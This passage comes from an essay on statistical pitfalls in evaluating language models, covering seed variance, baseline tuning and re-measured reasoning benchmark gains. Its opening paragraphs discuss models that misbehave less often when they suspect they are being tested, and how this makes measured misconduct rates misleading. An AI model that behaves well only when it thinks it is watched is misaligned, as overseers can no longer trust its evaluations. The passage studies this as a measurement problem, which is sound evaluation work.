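Suppose two models both misbehave in 1% of runs when they suspect a test and in 10% when they don't. Model A suspects a test 96% of the time and model B 20% of the time. A's measured rate is 1.4% and B's is 8.2%, so A looks about six times safer, even though both misbehave equally often when they don't suspect a test. Similarly, if post-training makes a new checkpoint of a model better at spotting tests, its measured misconduct can fall even if it behaves no better in real use.

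The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because of its suspicion. A model can suspect a test and still act as it would have otherwise, and one that thinks the scenario isn't real might behave worse. Evaluators can check by comparing misconduct in runs with and without signs of suspicion, though the two sets of runs may also differ in how tempting the scenarios were. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, which would make the measured recognition rate too low.

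It is rarely practical to compare only the runs in which neither model voiced suspicion. If a model recognises the test in 96% of runs, only about 40 of 1,000 runs are left. Four cases of misconduct among those 40 would give a 95% interval of 4% to 23% for the misconduct rate. More realistic scenarios leave more usable runs. A lower misconduct rate is weak evidence that one model will behave better in ordinary use, unless both models recognise the test at similar rates or the evaluator has shown that recognition doesn't change their behaviour.

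## Testing a training method instead of one model

A paper about a new training method often compares one checkpoint trained with the method to one trained without it. Even a fair and precise comparison of the two may not show that the method is better, because rerunning either recipe would produce a different checkpoint.

### Why two runs of one recipe differ

A training seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which answers the model samples and learns from. Generating more answers from one checkpoint doesn't show how much the seed matters, because every answer comes from the same weights.

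Let $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ be the standard deviation of the true scores of checkpoints from different runs, and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ the standard deviation from rerunning the evaluation. If a researcher trains $R$ checkpoints and evaluates each one $E$ times, the average score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{RE}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 2 points and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ is 1 point. Evaluating one checkpoint once gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Evaluating that checkpoint 100 times lowers the standard error only to 2.0, while training four checkpoints and evaluating each once lowers it to 1.1.

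### Five conclusions that a repeat run overturned

Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks comparing recipes for teaching models to reason in Greek before they measured how much results vary with the training seed. To measure this, they trained one configuration of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B three times, changing only the seed, and tested each checkpoint with greedy decoding on the same 1,000 questions.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
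|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The best and worst runs differed by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written. They calculate that detecting a true difference of 6.3 points with 90% power would take about 11 runs per recipe, and that detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40.

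The same noise also weakens claims that a change has no effect. A model trained on a quarter of the examples, chosen for well-structured reasoning, scored 69.5, and one trained on a random quarter scored 69.0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that data selection has no effect. But if single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as these three seeds suggest, the 95% interval for the difference between two runs is about ±12 points, so selection could help or hurt by several points.

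The 4.4 is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Most of the 4.4 comes from the one bad run, so the cause may be an occasional training failure rather than steady variation.

All three seeds produced models that reasoned almost entirely in Greek, with median reasoning lengths between 132 and 152 words. The base model never reasoned in Greek on these questions and its median length was 1,010 words, so three runs are enough to show that fine-tuning changed both the language and the length. Some other measures of behaviour varied more between seeds, as the table's last column shows.

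One finding about accuracy also held up. Across 15 separately trained models, a second phase of training that mixed in examples without reasoning lowered accuracy by about 6.9 points (permutation test, p = 0.0008). That effect is smaller than the range between the three seeds, but it is credible because it is based on many runs.

### A gap measured with three runs per method

Here is an invented comparison with three training runs for each method:

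| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 74 | 72 | 2 |
| B | 73 | 75 | 77 | 75 | 2 |

The gap is 3 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{3}+\frac{2^2}{3}}=1.63.$$

The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the standard deviation is known. Here it is estimated from only six runs, so the multiplier comes from the t-distribution and is 2.78. The 95% interval is 3 ± 4.5, or −1.5 to 7.5 points. This includes zero, so the runs don't show that B is better. If the means and standard deviations stayed the same, five runs per method would narrow the interval to 0.1 to 5.9, and ten would narrow it to 1.1 to 4.9.

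Some published comparisons have much smaller standard deviations. In *DyCo-RL*, Lin, Shu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about images, first with GRPO and then with a version that gives more weight to words for which the model attended to the appropriate source, image or text. They ran each with three training seeds and one fixed evaluation seed. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. They ran their own method and two others, AutoRefine and Thinker, with five seeds each.

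Others have much larger ones. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents choose the fine-tuning data for small models, and repeated the process with three seeds. The table applies the calculation above to all three studies.

| Comparison | Runs each | Standard deviations | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: DyCo-RL over GRPO, 3B model | 3 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
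| Lin and colleagues: DyCo-RL over GRPO, 7B model | 3 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 to 3.0 |
| Ma and colleagues: SD-Search over AutoRefine | 5 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| Ma and colleagues: SD-Search over Thinker | 5 | 0.8 and 0.7 | −0.1 | −1.2 to 1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues: Claude Code over Codex, programming | 3 | 1.7 and 6.9 | 6.6 | −5 to 18 |

The largest gap in the table is the least certain. SD-Search reliably outperforms AutoRefine with this base model on these benchmarks, and its average was higher on every seed. The intervals cover only variation between runs, not variation from using different questions or a different base model.

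### What the size of the spread seems to depend on

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but test size clearly matters. For SD-Search, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.7 points on TriviaQA, which has 11,313 test questions, and 2.6 points on Bamboogle, which has 125. Much of the variation on Bamboogle is probably evaluation noise.

Averaging over benchmarks removes only some of the variation between training runs. If SD-Search's results on its seven benchmarks varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, but the actual figure is 0.8. Some runs therefore seem to produce a checkpoint that is better or worse on several benchmarks at once, and adding more benchmarks won't remove that variation.

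The spread may also be larger when training changes the model more, or teaches it a format that some runs fail to learn. Lin and colleagues trained models that already followed instructions, using one pass over 11,000 examples and a very small learning rate. The Greek study used a much larger dataset to teach a new way of reasoning. Its worst run had the lowest logic score and the most missing answer lines.

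The measured variation also depends on how much of the process the researchers repeat. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, most standard deviations across seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but they reached 5.6 on maths for Claude Code and 6.9 on programming for Codex. Two runs of the same agent shared few datasets, even when they used the same base model. The standard deviations therefore probably reflect differences in the agents' choices as well as in the fine-tuning.

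The type of training doesn't explain the pattern. Ma and colleagues found that results varied slightly less with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, but both studies with large spreads used supervised fine-tuning.

### Tuning the new method more than the baseline

Training with more seeds can't correct for a poorly tuned baseline. Researchers often tune their own method but run the baseline at its default settings, so part of the reported gain may come from the tuning.

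Lin and colleagues used the official settings for GRPO and the other baseline algorithms. For their own method, they report results for different reweighting strengths on the same seven benchmarks they used for their main results. GRPO averaged 47.4.

| Reweighting strength | 0.1 | 0.2 (used) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 48.7 | 49.3 | 48.9 | 46.6 | 44.8 |

Neighbouring strengths also beat GRPO, so picking the best one explains only a small part of the lead. A better-tuned baseline could reduce the lead more. Raising the number of answers sampled per training prompt from 4 to 16 added 1.4 points to DyCo-RL, nearly as much as its 1.8-point gain over GRPO. The number of sampled answers is an ordinary GRPO setting, so a fair test of DyCo-RL's best performance would tune it for the baseline too.

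Preference optimisation has a setting that matters even more. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to prompt $x$, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The bracket measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. Once $\beta$ times the bracket reaches about 3, the pair has little further influence. With $\beta=0.5$ that happens when the bracket reaches 6, but with $\beta=0.01$ it has to reach 300. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move much further from its starting point.

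When Najafi and Fyshe compared DPO with their own method, MMPO, they retuned the baselines for each model size, then trained for five passes over the data with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. They measured win rates against the model before preference optimisation. On Llama-3.2-1B, DPO's win rate fell from about 45% to 12% with $\beta=0.01$, but reached 51% late in training with $\beta=0.05$. MMPO finished at 51% to 54%, so its final lead was about 40 points or almost nothing, depending on DPO's $\beta$.

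Which method wins can also depend on when training stops. On SmolLM2-360M with $\beta=0.01$, DPO's win rate fell from 71.8% after one pass to 53.2% after five, while MMPO's rose to between 65% and 67%. MMPO is therefore ahead after five passes, but DPO is ahead if each method is judged at its best.

Tuning two methods with equal effort doesn't guarantee good settings for both. Najafi and Fyshe chose settings by how often the trained model's internal score ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one on held-out pairs. $\beta=0.01$ always scored best on this measure, even though DPO collapsed at that value on Llama-3.2-1B. It was also the smallest value in their main comparison, so a wider search might have found a better one.

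Giving both methods identical settings can also be unfair. On Llama-3-8B, the best learning rate for DPO was a tenth of MMPO's, so a shared learning rate would have been worse than the best setting for at least one of them.

To compare two training methods fairly, a researcher gives both the same number of trial runs and chooses their settings and stopping points on separate validation questions, using the measure that the claim is about. The researcher then retrains both with new seeds, because the best of many trial runs scored well partly by luck.

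### Repeating the comparison on other base models

Najafi and Fyshe's results also show how much a comparison can depend on the base model. The table gives each method's highest win rate across the three values of $\beta$ and five passes.

| Base model | MMPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 68.1 | 16.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 67.5 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.3 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.4 | 64.5 |

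Each method wins on two models. The small gap on Llama-3-8B could easily be noise. On SmolLM2-135M, the DPO-trained model lost to its starting model more than 80% of the time. This suggests that the training went wrong, so that comparison is weak evidence of how DPO performs with settings that work.

They also could not reproduce the published finding that another method, SimPO, outperforms DPO. They write that DPO won in all their experiments, but on SmolLM2-135M SimPO peaked at about 37%, well above DPO's 16.3%. The original SimPO study trained every weight of 8-billion-parameter models, whereas Najafi and Fyshe trained only a small set of added weights at that size. Their result therefore shows only that SimPO's lead doesn't hold in every setup, not that the original result was wrong.

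Changing only the size of the base model can change which training method scores higher. Ma and colleagues report that Thinker, which learns from examples built with a 72-billion-parameter teacher, beat AutoRefine by 2.5 points on Qwen2.5-3B but trailed it by 0.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. The 7B gap is too small to show that AutoRefine is better at that size, but Thinker no longer had the clear lead it had at 3B.

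A large gain on one base model may also reflect an unusual weakness in that model. After Claude Code's final round of choosing data, medical scores had risen by 13.1 points on Ministral-3-3B, 1.4 on Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.6 on Olmo-3-7B. Wang and colleagues note that the Ministral base model often failed to end its answers with an option letter, so part of its gain came from learning the format.

Replication should include more than one model family, because models in the same family may share contaminated training data or learned behaviors. DyCo-RL raised average scores with four reinforcement learning algorithms on three models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all three models were from the Qwen family.

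### When only one large run is affordable

Many developers can't afford to train a large model twice, but they can estimate the variation between runs by repeating the comparison several times on a smaller one. Ma and colleagues' five seeds on the 3B model provide such an estimate. On the 7B model, starting from the base version, SD-Search scored 1.6 points more than AutoRefine. If single runs again have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.1, so this lead alone is weak evidence. SD-Search also led at 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, which makes the result more convincing.

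The estimate of variation between runs has to come from a similar setup. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) selected training examples in which the model reasoned at length before using a tool. After reinforcement learning, their model scored 69.8%, compared with 68.4% for one trained on randomly selected examples with a similar mix of sources, tools and lengths. A gap of 1.4 points between two runs would be convincing if the standard deviation were 0.3, as in Lin and colleagues' study, but would be almost no evidence of a difference if it were 4.4, as in the Greek study.

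Evaluating several checkpoints from the large run shows whether a lead depends on when training stopped. The rule for choosing among them has to be fixed in advance. On Qwen3-4B-Base, Claude Code's data choices lowered the science score by 1.8 points at the final checkpoint but raised it by 1.4 at the checkpoint that did best on the feedback tests. The gain was 3.4 points when Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoint by its score on the science test itself. Checkpoints from one run share the same starting weights and data order, so agreement among them does not replace a second run.

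A series of runs that changes one setting in steps can provide some replication even if no run is repeated. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate programming models with increasingly strict speed requirements. On hard problems, stricter requirements led to fewer programs that were too slow and more that were wrong, while the share of problems solved barely changed. They compared these shares using averages over each run's last four checkpoints. Random variation between runs would be unlikely to produce such an orderly pattern, and Zheng and colleagues report that it also held across seeds at 7 and 32 billion parameters.

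If the developer can't afford any of this, it can still make a claim about the two checkpoints, because that claim doesn't require a second training run. If the method has also been tested on smaller models, the developer can report that it helped on those models and that the one large run was consistent with those results.

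## What happened when published gains were measured again

Since 2025, several groups have rerun released models under the same settings to check the published gains. Some gains disappeared, others held, and a few models scored higher than their developers had reported.

### Open-RS3's 46.7% on AIME 2024

In early 2025, Dang and Ngo trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, with 50 steps of reinforcement learning. They reported that the resulting model, Open-RS3, scored 46.7% on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran both models ten times in the evaluation framework Dang and Ngo had used. Open-RS3 scored 29.7 ± 4.6 and its starting model scored 28.7 ± 4.8.

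The ± here is the standard deviation between runs, so it describes how far a single run might stray. The average of ten runs is more precise, and the gap between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.6^2}{10}+\frac{4.8^2}{10}}=2.1\text{ points}.$$

With ten runs per model, the multiplier is 2.10, so the 95% interval for the 1-point gain is −3.4 to 5.4 points. Dang and Ngo had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and other tests, far outside that interval. Tu and colleagues measured Open-RS3 at 30.9% with 32 answers per problem, about the same as the starting model in their runs.

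The standard error of 2.1 points leaves out data noise, the effect of any setting that suits one model better and, for a claim about the method, the variation between training runs. On MATH500, Sida Wang typically found data noise to be at most about half as large as the prediction noise of a single run. If it were half as large on AIME, the standard error would rise from 2.1 to about 3.9 points. Noise of that size would still be unlikely to produce a gain of 10 points or more.

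Neither re-evaluation explains why the published score was so high. The score equals exactly 14 of 30 problems, which could come from a single run, but Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 samples per problem for this model. Luck in one run would probably explain only part of the difference. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), single runs of a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 13.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2025, with an average of 23.6%. The best run was about 10 points above average, while Open-RS3's published score is 17 points above its re-measured average.

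### A gain that held: DeepScaleR

DeepScaleR-1.5B started from the same model and was trained with about 1,750 steps of reinforcement learning. Its developers reported 43.1% on AIME 2024, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 37.0%, and Tu and colleagues measured 38.5%. The reported score was therefore about 5 points too high, though DeepScaleR-1.5B still scored higher than its starting model.

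| Test | Starting model | DeepScaleR | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 to 13.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 to 12.5 |

With the same allowance for data noise as before, the standard errors become 4.8 and 4.0, so neither contest alone is strong evidence. The average gain over both is about 8 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is hard to attribute to chance.

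The gain on AIME 2025 may be smaller than 8 points. It was 6.5 points in Tu and colleagues' runs and 4.4 in another comparison in Hochlehnert and colleagues' paper. DeepScaleR also gained 2.9 points on MATH500 and 3.1 on OlympiadBench, but only 0.5 on Minerva.

### Other models trained from the same start

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR was the only one of these models with robust gains. The table shows the same calculation for five of them. The ± value is half the width of the 95% interval for the gain, which accounts only for variation between runs.

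| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 ± 4.4 | 2.4 ± 5.5 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 ± 5.1 | 1.7 ± 4.4 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 ± 4.9 | 1.7 ± 5.5 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 ± 4.3 | 4.7 ± 4.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 ± 5.4 | 8.0 ± 4.5 |

The conclusion seems too harsh on FastCuRL, which improved on both contests. It also gained 3.0 points on MATH500 and 4.1 on OlympiadBench, about as much as DeepScaleR. STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is less certain than its interval suggests, because Tu and colleagues measured the model's score at 31.5%, less than half a point above the starting model's.

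A gain that isn't significant in this table may still be real. With a standard error of 2.1 points, ten runs detect a true 6-point gain only 80% of the time and usually miss a 3-point gain.

### Training from base models and on worked solutions

Reinforcement learning helped base models more clearly. This selection from the same table shows average scores for 7-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
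|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base model | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | RL from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | RL from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | developer's post-training | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base model | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL from Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | developer's post-training | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
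| OpenThinker-7B | SFT from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 12 and 15 points on MATH500, but part of each gain may come from the prompt. Wu and colleagues measured 72.2% for the same base model without a template, which would reduce the gains to 4 and 7 points. A standardised evaluation can therefore also give a baseline that is too low.

Open Reasoner-Zero stood out because it beat the developer's Instruct model. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it did so on every benchmark, but their table shows it 3.3 points behind on Minerva. Its lead on AIME held up in *ScaleDiff* (2025), which also ran each model ten times and measured the lead at 5.7 points on AIME 2024 and 6.0 on AIME 2025.

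Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalises better than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker gained 18 points on AIME 2024 and 19 on AIME 2025, while LIMR's 10-point gain on the older contest disappeared on the newer one. This is good evidence that OpenThinker's gain is real, but it is a weak comparison of training methods:

- OpenThinker learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, whereas LIMR had to learn from its own attempts.
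- The evaluation allowed the Qwen2.5-Math models only 4,096 tokens per answer, compared with 32,768 for OpenThinker, which leaves little room for long reasoning on hard problems.
- DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner-Zero also used reinforcement learning and kept their gains on AIME 2025.

### Later models and longer answers

The models trained with reinforcement learning in this re-evaluation had at most 7 billion parameters and date from the first months after DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025. Later training runs that started from distilled models did better. In *ScaleDiff*'s runs, for example, AceReason-Nemotron-7B scored 64.3% on AIME 2024 and 50.3% on AIME 2025, while its starting model scored 53.0% and 41.7%. Both gains are about four or more standard errors.

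*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to their starting models. Each model generated eight answers to each of 300 physics problems. At roughly the token limits used in training, 16 of the 20 scored 1.9 to 17.8 points higher than their starting models, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of problems, which the spread between runs does not capture.

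DeepScaleR gained 5.1 points (3.1 to 7.1). STILL-3 gained 3.0 (1.4 to 4.7), so it probably did improve, but ten runs of AIME were too noisy to detect the gain. Open-RS3 gained 0.3 (−0.7 to 1.4). This result adds little to the earlier evidence because, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, both models finished only 21% of their answers.

Yang also asked how much of each gain came from finishing within the limit. If a model finishes a share $f$ of its answers and gets a share $a$ of the finished ones right, its score is $fa$. The change from the starting model is then

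$$f_1a_1-f_0a_0=\underbrace{(f_1-f_0)\,a_1}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{f_0\,(a_1-a_0)}_{\text{accuracy once finished}},$$

where 0 marks the starting model and 1 the trained one. (Yang separates out a third part, for problems that one model solves and the other finishes but never gets right. It never exceeded 2.1 points.)

The largest gain, ProRL v2's 17.8 points, came entirely from finishing more answers. With an 8,000-token limit, the starting model completed 45% of its answers and ProRL v2 completed 99%. On 276 recent contest problems with a 24,000-token limit, DeepScaleR raised the share of finished answers from 74% to 97%, which accounts for 7.0 points of its 8.1-point gain. The remaining 1.1 points understate its improvement in accuracy, because the extra problems it finishes are harder. On problems that both models nearly always finish, its accuracy rose by 4.3 points.

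DeepScaleR's lead on AIME probably also came partly from finishing more of its answers within the token limit. The model it was trained from still left 20% of its answers to the contest problems unfinished at 28,000 tokens, close to the limit in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. Finishing sooner saves money for anyone who pays by the token, but it is different from reasoning better.

When both models had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from accuracy, though some of this was due to grading. Yang had a language model examine comparisons from 40 problems on which the trained model did better, and 12 of the comparisons differed only in the form of the answer or its grading.

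Yang's results also show that a re-measurement can underrate a model. Polaris-1.7B showed no gain over its starting model at temperature 0.6, but at 1.4, the temperature its developers use, it finished more answers and scored 1.9 points higher (0.1 to 3.7). When Yang used a temperature and token limit close to those of the original evaluations, all five models scored within 4 points of their published AIME 2025 results.

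### Seven papers with low baselines

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including three that rewarded a model's own confidence, the one-training-example paper and *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's figures or with Hochlehnert and colleagues' results. Most of the papers' baselines were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored below the untrained model's score from these other sources. They suspected that the low baselines came from problems with formatting, answer extraction, temperature and length limits.

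For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Shao and colleagues reported a baseline of 49.4%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Prabhu co-wrote both the critique and that re-evaluation, but two other papers, SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero, report similar baselines of 63.6% and 64.8%.

One reader objected that the critics had compared published numbers without rerunning the trained models. A better setup might raise the scores before and after training by the same amount, which would leave the gain unchanged. With correct rewards, Shao and colleagues' model reached 78.5%. The size of the gain depends on what the better setup would do to that score:

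| Effect of the better setup on the trained model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64.3 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| raises it by half as much as the baseline | 64.3 | 86.0 | 21.7 |
| raises it by as much as the baseline | 64.3 | 93.4 | 29.1 |

The case in the last row is unlikely, because the developer's own Instruct model scored only 82.9% in the standardised runs. Post-trained models also tend to gain less than base models from a better prompt, as the template tests showed. The true gain is therefore probably well below 29 points, but measuring it would require a rerun.

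Chandak and colleagues agreed that rerunning every model in one setup would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released their trained checkpoints. Their main point was that if better generation settings alone can raise the score, it isn't clear that the training improved reasoning. They acknowledged that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model without worked examples to a baseline that had them, but argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

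The critique therefore shows that the papers gave too little evidence to tell how much the training had helped, not that the seven methods failed. The missing test is now possible for one of them, because *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* links to the code and models. Its team replies that its results hold across several prompts. The team also found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text scored higher than the prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation, which suggests that even the 64.3% baseline was not the model's best.

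Others have since overstated the critique. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls the critics replicators who "failed to see improvements", although they hadn't repeated any of the training or rerun any trained model. The same paper cites a better-established case of weak baselines outside language models. In 2024, McGreivy and Hakim found weak baselines in 60 of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved certain equations faster than standard numerical methods.

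### Errors in both directions

Tu and colleagues compared published scores with scores from standardised runs, which averaged over 32 answers per problem. A positive difference means the published score was higher.

| Model | Test | Published | Standardised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 | +15.8 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 | +7.9 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 | +6.1 |
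| Polaris-7B | AMC 2023 | 89.0 | 93.6 | −4.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.1 | 38.5 | +4.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | AIME 2024 | 78.6 | 77.3 | +1.3 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | AIME 2025 | 67.4 | 66.0 | +1.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 | −1.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 48.1 | 45.6 | +2.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 33.9 | −0.5 |
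| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 | −6.4 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | MATH | 91.9 | 92.0 | −0.1 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | Minerva | 48.0 | 39.3 | +8.7 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | OlympiadBench | 60.2 | 64.6 | −4.3 |

Eight of the 14 published scores were too high by this measure and six were too low. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning's errors almost cancel out. Its average over the six tests was 60.1% as published and 60.2% in the standardised runs, so deliberate inflation is unlikely to explain them. On AIME 2024, though, the published scores were too high for six of the seven models, as we would expect if developers tend to publish favourable results from a small, noisy test.

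The AceReason and DAPO results were essentially replicated. AceReason's developers had averaged scores over 64 answers per problem and DAPO's over 32, and the differences of 1 or 2 points are about what sampling noise would produce. STILL-3's developers had used five answers per problem, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, too small to explain a difference of 7.9.

Tu and colleagues attribute the differences partly to sampling and prompts and partly to mismatched metrics and test versions. For example, some evaluators use a 40-problem version of AMC 2023, while Wu and colleagues used 83 AMC problems. Tu and colleagues therefore treat the table as evidence of how sensitive scores are to evaluation choices. The table doesn't show that the gains shrank, because it compares only the trained models' scores, and a change of setup might have moved the baselines too.

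### What a reader can detect from the paper

A reader can find some of these problems without running anything, but can rarely work out how large their effect was.

| Cause | What the paper may reveal | What needs a rerun or more data |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | number of questions and of answers per question | whether the developers picked a lucky run |
| Low baseline | a score well below other results for the same model and test | the trained model's score in the better setup |
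| Different metric or test version | how many answers went into the score, and how many problems the test has | the score under a common definition |
| Tight length limit | the limit and the truncation rate | whether the lead survives a higher limit |
| Leakage or tuning to the test | a gain that is missing on newer tests | how much of the old gain was memorised |
| A lucky training run | number of training seeds | how far another run would differ |
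| Engine or hidden default | the engine's name and version, if given | the effect on each model |

Open-RS3's score came from only 30 problems, which should have raised doubts before anyone reran it, but readers could not have learned from the paper that the true gain was close to zero. When a baseline looks low, readers can compare it with other scores for the same model before post-training, as long as the scores come from the same test. For example, the 55.4% that Qwen's developers published for Qwen2.5-Math-7B covers the full MATH test, so it isn't directly comparable with scores on MATH500.

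Papers often don't report the number of training runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) audited 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found evidence from repeated training in only one of the 15 on reasoning, compared with nine of the 27 on agents or both. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) retracted two of its own claims after training with five seeds. An earlier draft had relied on a single run, but the rate at which the agent made a particular click ranged from 0% to 86% across the five seeds.

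Disclosing a discrepancy can make it much easier to resolve. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states that its Qwen3 baseline is lower than the Qwen team's published figure, and notes that this alone doesn't prove an error in either evaluation. The researchers provide a script that reproduces their number and the scores of individual seeds. They also average two fixed checkpoints from each run instead of choosing the best one. Their programming test has only 90 problems, all used for validation, so they warn that small differences don't show that two methods are equally good.
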